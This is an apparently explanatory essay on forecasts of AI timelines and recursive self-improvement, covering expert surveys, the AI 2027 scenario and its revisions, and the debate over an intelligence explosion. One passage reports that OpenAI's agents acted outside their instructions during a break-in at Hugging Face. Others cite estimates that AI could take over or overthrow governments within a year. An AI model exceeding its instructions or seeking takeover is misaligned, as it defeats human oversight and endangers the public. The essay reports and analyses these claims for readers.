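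Even these dates depend partly on the analysts' choices. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that this takes several judgement calls. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 34% within 40. A constant chance of 10% per decade fits these answers and implies a 50% chance within 66 years, although the researcher gave no forecast beyond year 40. A curve that flattens out would give a later date.

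About 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers Grace's team invited took part in the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some questions required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that researchers optimistic about the field's potential may be overrepresented. Both complaints suggest that the survey's dates are too early. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the survey that critics underrate its methods, partly because earlier write-ups described them too briefly.

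### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

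The panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, under a demanding definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It also has to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same post describes the milestone differently, as beating *top* human performance on most non-physical tasks.)

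The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Quoting 2050 without the condition overstates the experts' confidence. An 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, give a 40% chance by 2050. Interpolating between the panel's figures puts the year when the unconditional chance reaches 50% at around 2057.

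The panel is forecasting its own future opinion, and its answers can be misread as probabilities of the events themselves. Someone who is sure that a quarter of the panel will call AI progress rapid has not given rapid progress a 25% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute misread answers to a question of this kind in the panel's first report, and corrected the mistake after critics noticed it.

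The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave an average probability of 35% to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture. Experts gave 11% and superforecasters 8.5% to level 10, where Silver puts the rise of humans and where a singularity in Vinge's or Kurzweil's sense would belong. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

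The panel also predicted when an AI model would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 (2,778 in the whole survey) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| 774 of those researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
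| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| Panel superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 |

Few surveys ask about the acceleration of AI research itself, but METR did so in a pilot study published in August 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main question was how likely AI progress was to triple in pace soon, so that two years would bring as much as 2018 to 2024 had. Forecasters put the chance at 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects, and lower without that condition. METR later estimated that the pace at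 Anthropic had doubled, and said that a tripling would not be surprising. At that point, no one had shown that AI could outperform people on month-long projects. This suggests that the forecasters were too cautious, although METR's estimate covers one company rather than the whole field.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed AGI forecasts from five groups, including users of the forecasting website Metaculus. Every group had moved its estimates to earlier dates in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable. Their milestones also differ. Metaculus's main question on general AI requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a complicated model car, whereas the panel's definition of AGI includes no physical tasks.

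FutureSearch tracked named forecasters who had published at least two dated predictions of when most cognitive work would be automated. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly moved their predictions to earlier dates, in 2025 to later ones, and in the first months of 2026 to earlier ones again. Because their predictions tend to shift together, similar dates from several forecasters represent fewer independent opinions than the number of forecasters.

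### Twenty-five interviews from 182 invitations

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people at length in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two came from non-profit organisations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

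Only two of the researchers interviewed clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. They mentioned limited compute most often as a constraint. Academics were more doubtful than company researchers, most of whom saw a fairly clear path to automated research. However, one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher objected to the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement and expected gradual change.

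The team invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. The share of all those invited who had the concern expressed by 20 of the interviewees could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the other 157 shared it, to 97%, if all of them did. The true figure is presumably well inside that range, but the interviews cannot narrow it.

The invitation list also favoured people who work on the problem, and they usually think it matters. Seven participants came from a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight from conference workshops on related topics, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. Field and colleagues partly offset this by asking participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, and they don't claim to have measured a consensus. The contrast between companies and universities compares seven people with nine. With a sample this small and selected this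 way, "20 of 25" should not be quoted as "80% of AI researchers".

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Surveys combine many short answers, whereas in *AI 2027* Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described one possible future in detail. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, drawing on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI systems surpass the best human programmers, then the best AI researchers, and then people at nearly everything.

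The forecast estimated how long each step would take if only humans did the research, then shortened that time by the amount AI would be speeding up the work by then. If a step would take people four years, AI that makes research five times as fast would cut this to about ten months, and AI that makes it 25 times as fast would cut it to about two months. If the speed-up rises steadily from 5 to 25 as the work advances, the step takes about five months. The later dates therefore depend heavily on when the first milestone arrives and on speed-ups that nobody could measure in 2025.

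The title of *AI 2027* misled some readers. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because they spread a lot of probability over many later years.

They have since revised their dates repeatedly. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an *automated coder*, an AI that a company would rather keep using for software engineering than keep all its human software engineers, was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. They had shortened their estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. This reduction was a judgement rather than a measurement, made because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and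 it removes about one and a half doublings, or six months at the new pace.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They came to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An AI that gives no help has a speed-up of 1, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. If that amount keeps doubling, a speed-up of 3 becomes 5, then 9, then 17. The new method made their dates only slightly earlier.

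METR's assessment of Anthropic changed forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's best guesses that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the change, and conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

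The group used several methods to reach the new date. Extending the trend in how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research gives late 2027, as does a method based on the index of capabilities. None of these methods accounts for automation speeding up the trend further. The group's full model does, and its median is February 2027 when only simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 are kept.

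That last date is the most doubtful. In August, even the model's most aggressive version put the chance of at least a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. Selecting only the futures that match therefore leaves the model's extreme cases, which lead to early dates. But when an outcome with such a low modelled probability occurs, the model may be wrong, and its extreme cases are then no more trustworthy than the others. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the miss but reached no strong conclusions. Their forecast becomes later when they also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May.

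The revision also depends on METR's central estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.23. That is barely more than the figure for May, so there would be little reason to bring the dates forward.

So far the *AI 2027* scenario has held up well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the superhuman coder it predicts for March 2027 would arrive between about June 2027 and the turn of the year. Revenue is ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company is earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point. From their reading of METR, Lifland and colleagues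 also put AI's effect on the pace of research five months ahead. These comparisons test only the early part of the scenario, though, and the claims that made it famous are about what happens after AI surpasses human researchers.

### Superintelligence within a year

In November 2026, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration at Anthropic became self-reinforcing, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The argument depends on AI being the main reason progress is still so fast, which METR believes for reasons that Anthropic redacted. It also depends on labour and compute for experiments mattering about equally, which is how Cotra gets from a doubled pace to researchers who work about ten times as fast. Finally, better models have to keep speeding up the researchers who build the next ones.

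The last assumption makes the date so early. Suppose models improve as much in the next six months as they did in the past year, and the pace doubles after each improvement of that size. The following improvements then take three months, six weeks and so on, as in Solomonoff's series, and infinitely many fit into one year. If each improvement takes at least three months, only three fit in that year.

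Cotra called the extrapolation naive and the tenfold figure very uncertain. She had no part in METR's assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. By her own account, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. For the pace to keep rising, that help has to grow faster still, and one year of data from one company cannot establish that it will.

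The disagreement already has practical consequences for Anthropic. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

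Others changed their forecasts too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes many sceptics. The new dates should count as reactions to METR's report rather than as further evidence, since most of the people involved are working from the same public text.

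### How earlier forecasts turned out

The oldest forecasts with a deadline were too early. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky expected the singularity by 2021. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is still open, but it spans 25 years and only four remain. Kurzweil's forecasts of human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045 are also still open. Surveys have moved towards Kurzweil. In 2022, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2060, and in 2023 they gave the same odds for 2047. Although this is only a change in opinion, it makes his dates look less eccentric than they did in 2005.

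Recent short-range forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction. Todd, who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, compared predictions by its members, including his own, with what happened.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
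| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

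Todd had expected faster progress on both tests than most of the panel did. In his comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey in the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

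Mathematics produced the largest error. In December 2024, the survey that Grace leads asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. The solution came 14 years before that deadline, which counts against the 30% forecast, although one success does not refute it. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

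Superforecasters have also raised their estimates of the chance of AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, their median forecast was a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and about a 20% chance that he would by 2050. The 2026 panel's figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2047. The milestones differ, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

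### What a good record on benchmarks is worth

The misses in Todd's table are not independent, so forecasts that were years too late on mathematics and programming are weak evidence that AGI forecasts are decades too late, or that the panel's 2050 should be 2035. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and Todd says that his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the scale where progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Anyone who made both mistakes would be wrong about several benchmarks at once, and Todd's forecasts improved after he corrected these mistakes.

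Most of the same forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on output or employment by now. Moving every forecast earlier by the size of the error on benchmarks would have wrongly predicted upheaval in the labour market by 2026. The record on revenue is less clear. Revenue exceeded the superforecasters' figure, but Todd thinks his own prediction of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. The record therefore supports earlier dates for what AI can do on well-defined tasks, but gives much less reason to expect the consequences sooner.

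Benchmarks still matter because many forecasts of a transition are built on them. The panel's experts do not expect 80% success on eight-hour tasks until 2030. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or roughly six months at the pace METR measured for 50% horizons in models released since 2023. Horizons at 80% have been growing more slowly, but their growth would have to slow a great deal for the 2030 forecast to be right. If models pass eight hours in 2027, experts who put AGI in 2050 because they expected slow progress on such tasks should move their dates earlier, but those who chose 2050 because of everything else an occupation involves would not need to.

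Company leaders' good record is also hard to extrapolate because, when they predict what a model will do in six months, they may already have seen an early version of it. No one has had such a preview of what happens once AI does most of the research. Forecasters' skill at predicting a transition has hardly been tested, and the few predicted dates that have already passed, including Good's and Yudkowsky's, were too early.

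## Why forecasters disagree about agents

Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the future of AI on a podcast. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The host had planned a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he expected (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

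Many people who argue about whether AI agents are an early step towards the singularity agree on what agents can do today. Some disagree about what will happen next, and others mainly about what to call it.

### Those who say it has begun, or soon will

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." According to Axios, Elon Musk has said much the same since January, arguing that AI is already superhuman at many things. Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, says we are in the "foothills of the singularity". Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential".

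Musk's reason is weak, since a pocket calculator is also superhuman at something, and Hassabis's "foothills" are compatible with a singularity that is still decades away. OpenAI has claimed less than its chief executive. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the company as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems.

Chan and colleagues think that agents are closing a feedback loop in AI research that could soon run by itself. They wrote in September that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. One co-author is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the statement is more cautious than the one Altman made two months earlier. They expect AI research to be automated before most other work because it happens on computers, it has many clear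 measures of success, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

Another co-author, Jack Clark of Anthropic, believes that AI will take over AI research from end to end. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) says he holds this view reluctantly because its implications are so large. He expects a future that is nearly impossible to forecast, which is the singularity in the event horizon sense.

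Cotra thinks the loop is already much stronger than a doubled pace of progress suggests. She estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, meaning that each gets ten days of thinking, reading and typing for every calendar day. This is a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people.

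Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

### Powerful agents in a weak loop

Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve itself. But he claims that even fully autonomous self-improvement would not run away, because he estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. He still expects progress that is extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. He also admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In September, he argued partly that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's November finding of a doubled pace makes that harder to argue, though it does not yet show a runaway.

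Naam also doubts that large teams of agents add much. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives one possible reason in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, arguing that the more agents and compute a company applies to a problem, the more loss and repetition it gets. Suppose there are 1,000 equally promising ideas and each agent picks one at random. A thousand agents will test about 632 different ideas and 10,000 agents will test nearly all 1,000, so ten times as many agents cover only about 1.6 times as many ideas.

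The result depends on the agents not coordinating, since 1,000 agents that divided up the list would cover all of it. In his essay for Epoch AI, Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example of technology that lets one project use more compute at once. He thinks such technology has historically improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers and equipment to matter more. It is unclear whether it can keep up with a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a year or two.

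### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden transition. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. They restated their position that November in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with some of the *AI 2027* team, published in Asterisk.

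Some forecasters accept that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, much as machines now do most physical work. But they expect people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, and to keep the work of controlling AI and deciding how to use it. They also think that no company can build a system as capable as top humans purely in the lab. The system would have to learn from use in the real world, and the speed of that feedback would limit progress.

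*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic". The team expects a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years to produce models so capable that any list of things AI cannot do becomes irrelevant. The reply is consistent, but all its other answers depend on this loop, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts the loop.

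### What is the "self", and does it have goals?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that every improvement loop needs a signal to replace human judgement. A program's running time is such a signal, so an agent can make the program faster without asking anyone, but no comparable signal shows whether a research question is worth asking. He adds that the agents in a group are usually copies of one model, so without fresh input they may converge on the same ideas.

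This framing is useful because it replaces a vague question about selves with one about which human judgements have an automatic substitute. It does not rule out accelerating progress, because in Tadepalli's model research can keep speeding up without ever becoming fully automated.

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter object more directly to Altman's claim. They point out that a model's weights stay the same while it runs, so it learns nothing lasting from what it does. An agent also has no goals of its own, because the software around the model has to feed the goal back in at every step. They deny that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

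The first two points are correct about how most current agents work, but they matter less than Riemer and Peter suggest. Good's machine can design a better machine without changing its own weights, and a company can supply its goal. The third point is a good objection to ranking all minds on one scale, but Chalmers's second version of the argument depends only on skill at building AI. The objection that counts against Altman is that people still start and direct each round of training. Riemer and Peter also treat the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face as a security failure. They are right that it belongs in that category, because OpenAI's agents acted outside their instructions, which is evidence about how well people can control agents and not about whether AI progress is accelerating.

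### An explosion without a single mind

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas accept the idea of an intelligence explosion but think the usual picture of one, in which a single mind improves itself until it is godlike, is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the system he worked in was more intelligent than he was.

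They see the same pattern inside AI models. In experiments with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, they found that the written reasoning resembles a conversation in which several perspectives question and correct one another, and that the models do not do better simply by thinking for longer. Developers had not trained the models to reason in this conversational way, but it became more common when models were rewarded only for correct answers. Deliberately strengthening it also improved accuracy.

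Agents extend this to groups. An agent with a hard problem can make copies of itself, give each one part of the task and combine the results. Evans and his co-authors expect an intelligence explosion to grow "like a city", out of billions of people and eventually trillions of agents. They want as much effort to go into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They think large groups of agents will need well-defined roles, just as a courtroom depends on the roles of judge and jury, whoever fills them.

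Evans and colleagues argue persuasively against the idea of a single godlike mind, but most of the current debate is already about populations of AI workers. They also give no growth rate. When they write that the intelligence explosion is "already here", they mean conversations inside models and mixed teams of people and agents, which could exist whether AI progress was speeding up or slowing down. The earlier leaps on their list took centuries or longer.

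In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), the network scientist Petter Holme doubts that putting many agents together produces social intelligence, because groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity. The finding about reasoning models does not settle the matter, because a model debating itself over one hard question is very different from a million agents running a research programme.

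### Different definitions

Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet" on recursive self-improvement, by which it means a system that designs its own successor with full autonomy. Five months later, Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, put us in the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement. His evidence is that current AI speeds up the development of future AI, which Anthropic accepts. Linch also describes the process as "autonomous" and "runaway", which his evidence does not show.

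Forecasters' dates also depend on how they define powerful AI. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She distinguishes "adequacy", when AI could make at least some research progress with no people involved, from "parity", when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people would. When she wrote, she thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, and that parity might come a couple of years after adequacy. Two forecasters with the same expectations could therefore give dates years apart if one used adequacy and the other used parity.

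This part of the disagreement is about words, and it mostly disappears once each side says what it expects to observe.

### From checkable tasks to research judgement

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. After watching AI's progress in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, he now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

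Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, draws the opposite conclusion from similar progress. He agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years, but he expects this to make experiments much easier without making the resulting models "dramatically different in nature". He suspects that researchers inside companies expect AI to surpass them because they see how fast the engineering is improving.

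Forecasters disagree about facts here, and the evidence so far supports parts of both views. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is around 20 times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks. By this estimate, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks could often do easy-to-check software work that takes a person six weeks. The author had expected a factor of only about four. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is shorter than on METR's tasks.

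Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. Those researchers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did badly at deciding what evidence would answer the question and at abandoning failed approaches. Newer models may do better, but the experiment tested the skills that Patel's argument depends on, whereas success in mathematics mainly shows what AI can do once someone has stated the problem.

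AI research includes some work that can be scored automatically and some that can't, and forecasters disagree about how much future progress depends on choices of the second kind.

### Compute and experiments

Erdil told Patel that he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity", a software-driven explosion that fits ten years of progress into perhaps six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and says Kokotajlo gives it over 50%. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, also named data and compute as bottlenecks when Anthropic published its claims in June.

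Chan and colleagues offer a thought experiment in favour of the faster view. AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, so a much larger AI workforce should speed it up dramatically. The inference is weaker than it looks, because losing something essential can do more harm than extra amounts of it do good. Suppose that the pace of research is

2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute)

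with both inputs starting at 1. Cutting labour to a tenth makes research 5.5 times slower, but multiplying it by ten makes research only 1.8 times faster. Whether extra labour is more useful than this in AI research is a question of fact, which the experiments that Ho and Whitfill suggest could largely answer.

Erdil and Kokotajlo are also closer than their dates suggest. To go from 20% to 50% confidence that he is wrong, Erdil would need evidence four times as likely to appear if he is wrong as if he is right. Starting from 10%, he would need evidence nine times as likely, and one well-designed experiment could provide evidence that strong.

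### Which past to compare with

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where AI went from marginal to dominant very quickly. Toner, Beers and colleagues heard both kinds of comparison at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), they report that some observers see Good's feedback loop in the use of AI for research, while others see something like the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

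Past forecasts don't settle the disagreement either. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) recalls the warnings of 2023 and 2024 about AI dangers that did not appear when predicted. But recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low.

Forecasters disagree about which similarities between AI and earlier technologies matter, and this is a question of judgement as well as of facts and definitions. Cotra notes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would always have cut its output by 100%, because ploughs and combine harvesters do not farm by themselves. Electricity is therefore a good guide to how AI will spread while it still needs people, but no past technology can show what happens once a sector can run without them.

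### From capability to effects in the world

*AI 2027* argues that AI could transform the world within a decade, perhaps with nanofactories and swarms of solar collectors around the sun. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth. This difference would remain even if everyone agreed that AI will soon automate AI research.

Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to two technical questions. The first is how much data an AI system needs to learn a new task. A system that has mastered AI research could soon learn to run a factory if it needs very little data, whereas if it needs a great deal, somebody has to collect the data first. The second is how much a field depends on trial and error, where each experiment has to finish before researchers can design the next. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates, while Narayanan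 and Kapoor expect real-world constraints to keep limiting the speed of progress. The disagreement is about facts, and the performance of future systems on unfamiliar work will provide evidence.

People's experiences with AI currently differ. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discusses a comment from a reader who says he uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the gains Patel describes. Patel himself has long argued that models are less useful because they can't learn on the job. The reader's experience is good evidence about offices but weak evidence about AI companies, where staff know the models best and develop them partly for their own work.

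Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that automated research could accelerate AI dramatically while most of the public hardly notices. Critics would then conclude that the promises were empty. He may be right, but believers could use the same argument to explain away a real lack of acceleration, so it needs support from measurements inside AI companies.

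### Incentives and selection

In June 2026, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated slowdown. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not consider it a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic says it wants time for society and safety research to catch up. Salvaggio also mentions the share sale when he discusses METR's report, which he calls "commissioned by Anthropic". This makes METR sound less independent than it was, since METR took no payment.

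Lambert thinks the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any concern about AI. Staff were already anxious about how fast it was progressing, and now they watch thousands of agents work productively around them. People who expect an intelligence explosion are also more likely to take a job in AI safety or to accept an interview about it.

Sceptics also have interests at stake. The three people who wrote the *Science* paper all work with a Google research team, and in it they argue against policies "aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". Riemer and Peter direct a university programme for executives, who have more use for advice on gradual adoption than for warnings about runaway AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, like their opponents, have a widely read thesis to defend.

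Incentives don't show who is right, and some people argue against their apparent interests. Erdil works for a leading AI company and doubts that an explosion is near. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board and wants AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. Incentives are a reason to discount confident statements made without data, such as Altman's, but they are weak evidence about whether the measurements are accurate.

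### The same evidence in four models

Participants at the CSET workshop often misunderstood one another because they had different models of automation in mind. Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that each take people a month, and AI can now do seven of them almost instantly. The project takes three months instead of ten, and all four models in the report by Toner and colleagues are consistent with that result.

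| Model | What happens to the other three tasks | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Faster research soon automates them too | Progress keeps accelerating and people drop out |
| Fizzle | AI takes them over, but improvements become too hard to find | Capabilities level off early |
| Amdahl's law | They resist automation | Research stays about 3.3 times as fast |
| Expanding pie | New tasks that only people can do join them | People stay central, though progress may be very fast |

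Each side can also explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect slow progress can reply that those tasks were the easiest to describe and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance. That seems a little too pessimistic, because a view becomes less believable when its supporters need a new excuse every few months, even if each excuse is reasonable.

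### What opponents say would change their minds

The joint statement grew out of a CSET workshop in the same month, where Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The two teams agreed that AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that at the end of 2029 it might still fail at simple requests such as booking a flight to Paris.

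Narayanan and Kapoor have named observations that would count against their view. They accept that the normal-technology view will have failed or lost its usefulness if anyone develops and deploys, within the next decade, a system that matches top humans at virtually everything. They also wrote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement "is achieved". But the Asterisk piece gives no threshold for what would count as achieving it, and by the loosest definitions it has already happened.

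Some of the shared predictions now look doubtful. Both teams expected that AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, so the prediction already looks wrong for mathematics. They also agreed that partial automation would speed up AI research, "but not dramatically so". METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which Anthropic's own safety policy classes as dramatic. The teams had not agreed on a number for "dramatically", so whether this prediction failed depends on whether a doubling counts.

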